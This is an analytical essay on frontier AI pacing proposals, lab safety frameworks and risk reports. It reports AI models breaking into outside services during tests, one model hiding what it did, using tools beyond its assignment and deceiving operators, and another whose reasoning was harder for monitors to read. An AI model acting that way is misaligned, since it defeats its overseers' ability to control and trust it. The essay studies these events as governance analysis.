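METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons, its measure of how long a task AI can handle, were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table applies this to a model that starts with a time horizon of 20 hours.

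| Period | Where the period comes from | Growth | 20 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's own wait | 1.1× | 22 hours |
| Six weeks | The delay to its training run | 1.3× | 26 hours |
| 60 days | Shorter end of Amodei's proposal | 1.5× | 29 hours |
| 90 days | Longer end of the proposal | 1.8× | 35 hours |
| Six months | Longest gap between Risk Reports | 3.2× | 63 hours |

A 60-day wait would not prevent a full 1.5-fold increase in time horizons, because some progress would continue during the wait. Under Amodei's proposal, people would carry on with their research, with help from the previous model, and the supply of chips would keep growing. The doubling time also describes past progress on mostly software tasks, and it may not hold if companies change how they work. A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

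When staff wait to use a new model, the delay to their research depends on how much faster it would go with that model than with the one they already have. If research with the older model goes at a fraction s of the speed it would reach with the new one, a wait of w days delays research by w(1 − s) days. At s = 0.8, a 60-day wait delays it by 12 days and a 14-day wait by about three.

There is some evidence on how much a wait could slow progress. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to the Straits Times. Taking away every AI tool would then cut the pace roughly in half, so a 60-day wait would lose only about 30 days of progress. Taking away only the newest model should lose less. The loss would grow if AI did more of the research and each model were much better than the last. A wait would also be most useful in those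 conditions, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the total effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the rule applies to each new AI model. They are still far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, because research continues with an AI model only slightly behind the newest one.

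These figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number of days means little, but the general result is more reliable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each wait. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, so these longer waits could produce Amodei's extra year only if companies did almost nothing while waiting.

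A much longer wait would have more effect. The AI Futures Project has discussed a version that would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. At METR's doubling time, those systems would have less than a fifth of the time horizon of the newest ones. But a larger gap would mean that a company could gain more by breaking the rule, and that capability would jump further if a government repealed it. Forecasters call this unused progress an overhang.

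### When the clock starts

Developers often produce many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during one training run. If the waiting period begins with the first checkpoint, it may end before the dangerous version exists. If it begins when training ends, a company can delay it by calling the model unfinished and continuing to train it while staff use it.

annawang proposes that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint it wants to use. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps ten at first and eventually as many as 90. The fingerprint would stop the company from testing one version and using another. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if a patched model were needed to counter a harmful one.

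The proposal would let the company continue training the checkpoint during the wait. Blocking training too would slow progress more, but annawang argues that it would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also create an overhang, because researchers would keep discovering better training methods that they could not yet use.

With frequent checkpoints, a rule of this kind acts more like a constant lag than a series of pauses. Staff with a 60-day wait would always be using models that are about two months old. The table is more useful here because it shows the gap between the newest model and the one in use, which is about 1.5-fold in time horizon for a 60-day lag.

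### Choosing what to measure

A waiting period needs a test to determine which models are strong enough to be covered. Other pacing rules would directly cap some measure of progress. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, looks like a good measure to cap because it is a single number and the training requires large amounts of hardware that inspectors could find.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt that a cap on training compute would work. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better methods had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. A comment on *backslashN's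 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, so a cap might have caught some of the most capable.

A lower cap would soon become outdated. If better methods make compute three times as effective each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer that never exceeds the cap can still increase its effective compute ninefold in two years. backslashN also concludes that dangerous models may soon be within reach of groups whose computers are too small for an international agreement to monitor.

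In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often express it as "perplexity". Pachocki proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a certain standard. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute, because it also captures efficiency gains.

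The recent acceleration does seem to show up in pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A limit set 0.05 below the latest model's log-perplexity would take about four months to reach at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

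But pretraining loss doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In its reply to Pachocki, Anthropic raised the concern that a cap on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

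Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one part of a larger scheme. They argue that even a temporary limit helps unless faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained.

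A rule against runaway self-improvement may work better if it is based on measurements of the research process itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure is closest to the danger Amodei describes, but it is hard to define because a model can write nearly all of a company's code while people still choose every experiment. Outsiders would also have to rely on the company's records.

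### Too short, or too convenient

Häggström objects that a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. The comparison is fair if nobody can learn where the danger begins. Amodei thinks researchers can learn this from current models, in which case slowing down gives them time to do so. But 14 days is not enough under either view, and Amodei calls it a small first step.

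Others doubt his motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in a slower race, which would benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

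The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory tests and audits cost money, and a rich company can afford them more easily than a new one, although Parekh says the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The charge fits the waiting period for much stronger models less well. The leader is usually the first to have such a model, and a competitor could catch up during the wait by building a model only as good as those already in use. Anthropic also lost time to its own six-week delay, which no law required. But it would benefit if the law made its rivals wait too, and it has so far accepted only a fraction of the wait it recommends for everyone.

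Karpf objects that the industry should not police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, which is an argument for regulation, but not for letting the head of a leading company design it. The November plan partly meets this objection, since government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. But those testers would still need people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies they would be regulating.

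## What happens when a threshold is crossed

By the time a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has usually paid for most of the training, and customers may be waiting. That is a bad time to start deciding how cautious to be. Many frameworks therefore contain pre-committed responses, which are actions the developer says in advance it will take if a stated condition occurs.

A complete pre-committed response has a trigger, an action, a scope and a condition for resuming. In the imagined release, the trigger was the discovery of a general way around the filters. The action was to stop answering within a day, and the scope was everything on advanced biology. The developer could resume answering once the filters passed their test again.

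If a pause commitment has a vague trigger, the developer can deny that the trigger has occurred. The scope also needs to be clear, because "pause development" could mean stopping every experiment or only the largest one. The condition for resuming is the easiest part to neglect, and without it a developer can end a pause as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Even the imagined developer had no rule for resuming its interrupted limited release.

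Holden Karnofsky gave an early account of the idea in a 2024 paper on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under such a commitment, a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability must have certain protections in place, and will delay development or release if it needs time to prepare them. One of his examples is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does, and the commitment requires little of developers until then.

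Under this scheme, the developer should have the protections ready when the ability appears, and it stops work only if they aren't ready. It therefore has to know in advance which protections it will need.

### Four versions of the promise

The table compares what four developers said they would do at their highest danger levels. Google DeepMind has since issued a newer version of its framework.

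| Developer | Trigger | Action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches Critical in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or self-improvement | Halt further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches an "alert threshold", a warning that it may be near a critical capability level | Governance bodies review and approve a response plan, which can include a hold on development or release | Adequate protections are in place |
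| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development and limit access to a few experts | Mitigations bring the risk down |
| xAI, August 2025 | Keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | Shut the system down temporarily | xAI has a more targeted response |

Suppose a model has an ability that all these companies would consider catastrophic in the wrong hands, and its developer is confident that the model's filters will prevent misuse. OpenAI would have to halt development unless it had already specified a Critical standard. Meta could continue, because its policy requires it to stop only if it cannot mitigate the risk. xAI's clause would not apply until the running system made a catastrophe more likely, so it works as an emergency stop and does little to govern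 training.

If a model crosses a threshold, Google DeepMind would prepare a response plan. The policy clause quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* names bodies that might approve the plan, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, and leaves its contents to them. This suits a danger that nobody can describe in detail beforehand, but it also means that outsiders cannot predict what the company will do or easily accuse it of departing from its policy.

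In an early comparison of three frameworks, METR found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's protections were not good enough. This condition is sensible, but it makes the decision to halt depend mostly on the developer's opinion of its own protections.

OpenAI's clause looks the firmest of the four because its trigger is the model's ability alone. Its weakness is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, which the Preparedness Framework left for later. In Karnofsky's terms, OpenAI had specified the "if" but little of the "then". It planned to specify the rest before any model reached Critical, and wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" by then.

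The 2023 framework barred further development only of models that still scored critical after their protections were taken into account. The 2025 clause takes effect earlier, because protections do not count in deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. It is also easier to satisfy, because the developer only has to specify a standard.

### The July incident

OpenAI's clause was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test that July also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says nobody told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

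Critics outside OpenAI claimed the incident showed that a model had already reached Critical. The framework gives this claim some support, because one way to reach Critical is to carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal, and nobody had given the models even the goal of attacking Hugging Face. However, the incident also fits the High level, which covers automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Whether it amounted to Critical depends on how well defended the targets were and how new the methods were, and the framework sets no clear cutoff for either.

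The incident also exposed a gap at the next level down, High. The Preparedness Framework had warned in its entry for that level that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. Yet it required safeguards against a misaligned model only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a cybersecurity test counts as one. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which suggests that its customers were using models with stronger safeguards than its own testers were.

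OpenAI's framework had not prescribed any part of the company's response. The first step was close to a halt. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code "fairly quickly", in its words, and then decided case by case which work could resume.

### From a warning to a release

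Astra was not involved in the July incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some of the work on Astra but still planned to release it eventually. It called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described the slowdown as OpenAI's framework in operation, and said the real test was whether the framework would hold under commercial pressure.

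OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Engineers had yet to move many Astra workloads into more secure environments, and they gave priority to safety and alignment work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was "a good time to slow down", and The Next Web quoted Mia Glaese, a safety lead, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

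Other work continued, including smaller training runs and the Astra training and tests that already met the new requirements. Axios wrote in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that "neither is stopping", referring to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might warrant such a pause, although it had disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

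OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

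### What the response cost and achieved

OpenAI has not estimated the total overhead. Its 20% estimate for monitoring applies only to the computing power used to run the monitored models, not to update them, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to a whole training run. For example, if 60% of a run's computing power goes to having the model attempt tasks, monitoring all of those attempts adds about 12% to the total.

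The pauses probably lost more work time, and the amount lost depends heavily on a pause's scope. Suppose a company has 100 projects using a model. Thirty already meet the new security requirements, and engineers can bring ten more into compliance each week. If the company stops everything until the last project is ready, it loses 700 project-weeks. If it stops only the projects that fall short, it loses 280. OpenAI's approach after 7 August resembled the second approach.

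The partial pause disrupts less work, but its safety depends on whether the requirements are good enough, because nothing else protects the 30 projects that continue. A complete halt gives every team a reason to help finish the security work, whereas under a partial pause the teams still running can leave that work to others.

Customers are affected too. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops without that option.

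In return, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction by a factor of nearly five. The finished product also has separate filters, so these figures don't measure how often an attacker would succeed against it.

OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking exercises and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident, but it is weaker evidence about other behaviour because OpenAI designed the test after learning what had gone wrong.

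OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a broader check, a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal coding work. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. But the overview also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If the monitors that raised the flags depend on that reasoning, part of the drop could be bad behaviour they missed. OpenAI found this evasion mainly when it instructed the model to evade, and saw no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text. Even so, the response mainly produced a model that behaves better but is harder to monitor reliably.

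### Did OpenAI keep its commitments?

The clause about updating the framework is the easiest to judge. OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but had not done so when it rated Astra on 1 September. The version in force was still the one from April 2025, which contained no safeguards for the Critical level.

OpenAI broke no promise, since the clause only set an expectation, and the company's statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September included much of what an update would have contained. But the expectation was the framework's only assurance that somebody would think through the Critical standard before there was a model to apply it to, and OpenAI missed that purpose. It had several months' notice that the next level might be close, because it had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February.

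Compliance with the halt clause is harder to judge, because it depends on when the clause was triggered. The framework ties the halt to a model reaching Critical, and has no rule for a model that might have reached it. If only a formal rating counts, the trigger date is 1 September. By then OpenAI had specified new safeguards to its own satisfaction, so on this reading the clause required no halt and the company complied fully.

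One reading that makes the clause useful is that it was triggered on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical. OpenAI seems to have accepted something like this reading, since it began to act that day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". However, the framework uses the word "halt", and some Astra training was still running on 18 August.

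OpenAI's best reply is that the halt only has to last until it has specified the standard. If it wrote the new security requirements in the first days of August, it could properly resume any work that met them and keep the rest on hold, which is roughly what it did. A literal halt therefore need not be ruinous. In the example of the 100 projects, a company that took a week to write its requirements would lose 100 project-weeks to the complete halt and another 280 to the partial halt that followed.

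The reply is sound for isolation, network access and monitoring, which OpenAI described in some detail on 18 August. It is weaker for alignment, because OpenAI wrote then that it "now require[s] stronger evidence of aligned behavior" during training without saying how much evidence would be enough. The clause requires safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard", but OpenAI had not published that standard, so nobody outside the company could tell when it had met the condition for resuming. OpenAI probably complied with a generous reading of the clause, but it did not do what most readers in 2025 would have taken "halt further development" to mean.

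The two-week training pause changes this only a little. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the July incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September it said it had paused after the incident to give itself time to harden its training infrastructure. The most visible stoppage of the summer was therefore at least partly a reaction to an accident, and would probably have happened without the halt clause.

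The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. To meet this requirement, after 7 August the company isolated the model's workloads, encrypted the saved versions, monitored complete records of what the model did, and required new versions to pass an alignment test before staff could use them.

Astra developed its abilities before 7 August, though, so OpenAI must have trained it for some time under the looser rules, which had failed to contain other models in July. The duty to act early depends on a forecast, and there is little sign that OpenAI, which had also underestimated the model in the July incident, made one in time. The wording awkwardly gives a developer that forecasts badly, or not at all, fewer obligations than one that forecasts well.

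The last clause, on release, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and on 1 September OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards met this requirement. The restricted access to advanced cyber abilities, the higher refusal rate and the monitoring of customers' tasks support that judgement. OpenAI also published the test results and a system card.

The main criticism is that the framework doesn't specify a required level of assurance, an omission that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out. This matters more at the Critical level, where the framework doesn't even give examples of adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote the requirements, tested the model against them and declared the result sufficient, all within about four weeks and with a finished product awaiting release. The framework set no standard that the safeguards could have failed, though they may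 well have been adequate.

A pre-committed response should restrict a decision that the developer would otherwise make under pressure. For Astra, the trigger worked fairly well. OpenAI announced its doubts based on preliminary evidence, when it could have kept testing and said nothing. The framework had also defined the trigger more precisely than any other part, and had hardly defined the condition for resuming.

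### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI made a stricter decision, though no threshold required it. It cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), which cites a New York Times article. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

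Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, gives the reasons for the cancellation, drawing on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough. It also showed "higher levels of deception", trying to hide what it had or had not done during a task. It used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission.

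These are faults of behaviour, while the halt clauses concern ability. A model could be much less honest than GPT-6.1 Astra but only slightly more capable, and the capability thresholds would not capture the difference in honesty. The framework does cover misaligned models in its rules on safeguards. One acceptable claim under those rules is that a model has shown very few signs of deception. Astra's behaviour would have undermined that claim. OpenAI could have tried to rely on a different one, such as effective monitoring, but it chose to withhold the model.

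The decision is the best evidence from 2026 that OpenAI will give up a release for safety, because the company had so much freedom to decide otherwise. But cancelling an upgrade was a smaller sacrifice than holding back the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would have been. OpenAI was already selling a very capable model that was less than four weeks old, and it had launched two more, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before.

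Customers did not wait long for a successor, as OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The framework sets no maximum for deception or for acting without permission, so readers have no published limit for judging whether the new model is acceptable or only somewhat better than the one OpenAI cancelled. OpenAI could set such a limit by committing in advance to a response to bad behaviour. For example, it could commit not to release a model that conceals its actions more often than its predecessor did on a fixed set of tasks. It would have to keep the tasks secret from the people training the model, or its models would soon behave well only on those tasks.

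### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI wants its revised Preparedness Framework to combine its new safeguards across training and deployment, and said in August that it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already in progress. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in its proposal for safety cases that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it published an account of how it manages risk from training to deployment, including how it responds to and discloses incidents.

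None of these replaces the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year but described an update only as "potential", so it may have carried out its 2026 review and left the text unchanged. OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties, published in May, still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how the company handles the most serious risks. Three months later, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach.

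It is also unclear who is doing the rewriting. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

OpenAI has good reasons to take time over the new version. It learned a lot between July and September, and a framework written in the week after the incident would probably have concentrated on sandboxes and missed the kind of deception that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But the old halt clause remains in force for biology and self-improvement, and it still lacks a standard. The isolated environments and monitoring that OpenAI built for Astra would be useful in both areas, but its tests of cyber jailbreaks would not show whether an expert could use a model to design a new pathogen. If a model reached Critical in biology before the rewrite was finished, OpenAI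 would again be writing the standard after building the model.

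## Who weighs the risks and who can check the result

OpenAI judged for itself whether Astra was safe enough to release, and other developers do much the same. The people who decide whether a model is safe also run the company that wants to sell it, and anyone who checks their judgement usually does so later and with less information.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends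 heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can conflict. The same person approves releases, interprets the policy where it is unclear, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches. Anthropic has addressed the conflict over reports by letting staff take them to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, or to a board member if the report is about the officer. The board also gets an update on such reports every quarter. But when a release depends on an ambiguous clause, the officer still both interprets the clause and approves the release.

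Anthropic's board has more say over the policy than over the release of any single model. It must approve every change to the policy, but it normally learns of a release decision after the officers have made it. The board could still overrule or dismiss the chief executive, though that would be a drastic way to get a short delay. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk assessment and to approve the reviewers, but the policy does not let it stop a release.

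OpenAI's directors have a clearer veto. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. For models sold in the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks.

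The usefulness of a veto depends on the directors' information, most of which comes from the staff whose decision they are reviewing. A committee that meets a few times a year will also struggle to question a release that engineers finished testing the week before. Anthropic has tried to solve the information problem by publishing much of what its decision makers see.

### What a Risk Report must contain

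Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe each threat, the evidence on its models' capabilities and behavior, the protections in place, and the remaining risk. They must also give an overall rating and a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If a model poses a significant risk, Anthropic must acknowledge it even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The policy does not specify what happens if the benefits don't justify the risks.

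In each report, Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy changes or lapses in the protections it described last time, and reconsider earlier decisions to use new models internally in light of what it has learned since. This retrospective review is probably the most useful requirement, because it makes the company revisit specific claims that may have turned out to be false.

Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that a reader could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the board or the Trust can declare a report heavily redacted even if the two officers disagree.

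When an outside review is compulsory, the reviewer sees nearly everything, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticism that reveals no confidential details. But the reviewer receives the report up to a week after the board does and then has 30 days to comment, by which time the officers have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's, and may later require this.

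Some of the checking happens inside Anthropic. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a lightly redacted one. Until July 2026 all of them got the complete version, but as the company grew, Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. Such a review should catch lapses like the one Anthropic found in its first year, when it completed a round of tests three days late, but it would not catch a bad argument if Anthropic had followed the procedures.

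### The February 2026 report

Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

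The first full report followed in February 2026 and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. The risk from new chemical or biological weapons got the highest rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

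These ratings are hard to weigh because none has a number attached. Many people would call both a one-in-1,000 chance and a one-in-100,000 chance very low. For an event that kills seven million people, roughly the official toll of COVID-19, the first amounts to 7,000 expected deaths and the second to 70.

The determination takes up one short paragraph, which states that Anthropic's work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to do useful things. Four pages on benefits explain that Anthropic does this by directing its models towards especially valuable uses such as biology, developing safety methods that other companies can afford to copy, and informing governments and the public about AI. The examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofit organisations and a set of research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous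 28 days. The document does not estimate what any of this is worth.

All of these are benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company, and few depend on when it releases a particular model. If it had held back Opus 4.6 for two months to improve the safeguards, it would probably still have been a leading company. The determination therefore supports Anthropic's existence much better than it supports any release date, and it does not consider how long to delay a release, which a weighted trade-off is supposed to decide.

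Anthropic could fairly reply that a company that delays every model by two months soon stops being a leader. But then the benefits come from a long series of models, and they should be weighed against the risks of the whole series. The February report counts the risks of current models, which are smaller than those of the models Anthropic would have to build to stay a leader.

The report does discuss one downside of this kind. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help others build them sooner, because competitors can copy its methods, train on its models' answers or attract investors who have seen its success. These competitors may have weaker safeguards. Anthropic calls this a meaningful caveat to its low ratings, but it is unsure whether faster progress is good or bad overall and does not count this effect in the ratings.

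The most concrete example of weighing risks concerns new biological weapons. In February, Anthropic's filters covered known weapons but not all the uses that might help a team design a new one. Extending the filters to all those uses could block a lot of legitimate biology work. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. It accepted the higher risk rating for now because it judged that Opus 4.6 was not good enough at biology to give such a team much help. Readers can see the tradeoff Anthropic made, so they can dispute the decision.

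METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research that May, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating. According to the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed that the model could not replace them, up to a sixth of their colleagues might have disagreed, by the usual statistical standard. Employees may also be poor judges of whether a machine can do their jobs. Two weeks before it adopted the new policy, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out this threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

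METR criticised the argument, and the risk may well have been very low. But the review also came late. By May, Anthropic had already given selected organisations a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. An outside reviewer who needs two months to examine a model will often finish after a newer one is already in use.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low and disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its strongest product. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release, so the company gave up little by keeping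 it from customers.

It also did little to guard against sabotage, because staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, and Anthropic considers sabotage most likely during internal use. A more relevant precaution came earlier, when Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before its staff could use it widely and began with a limited trial in places with better controls.

The case for the low rating is more formal than February's. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into faults it knows about, unknown faults that affect a model's behaviour widely, and unknown faults that appear only in particular situations. For each group, the expected harm is

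p × h × u

where p is the probability that the fault exists, h is the harm it would do with no protections, and u is the share of that harm that the protections fail to prevent. If p is 10%, h is 10,000 units and u is 10%, the expected harm is 100 units.

Multiplying a small p by a small u gives a very small number, but both estimates can be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic argues that tests would probably have revealed a widespread fault and that monitoring would probably catch a model acting on one. Both arguments depend on the models being bad at acting covertly. If they are good at it, p might be 50% and u might be 100%, which makes the expected harm 5,000 units. Even a 5% chance of this would more than triple the overall expected harm, to 345 units. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models were good at acting covertly.

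Anthropic says its argument probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. The blogger leans toward calling the risk "medium" and notes that none of these terms has a strict definition. Without definitions, the disagreement is largely about tone. The policy also sets no action for a move from "very low" to "low".

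The strongest objection concerns monitoring. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when the incident at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. thezvi asks why anyone should be confident that Anthropic would notice something subtler.

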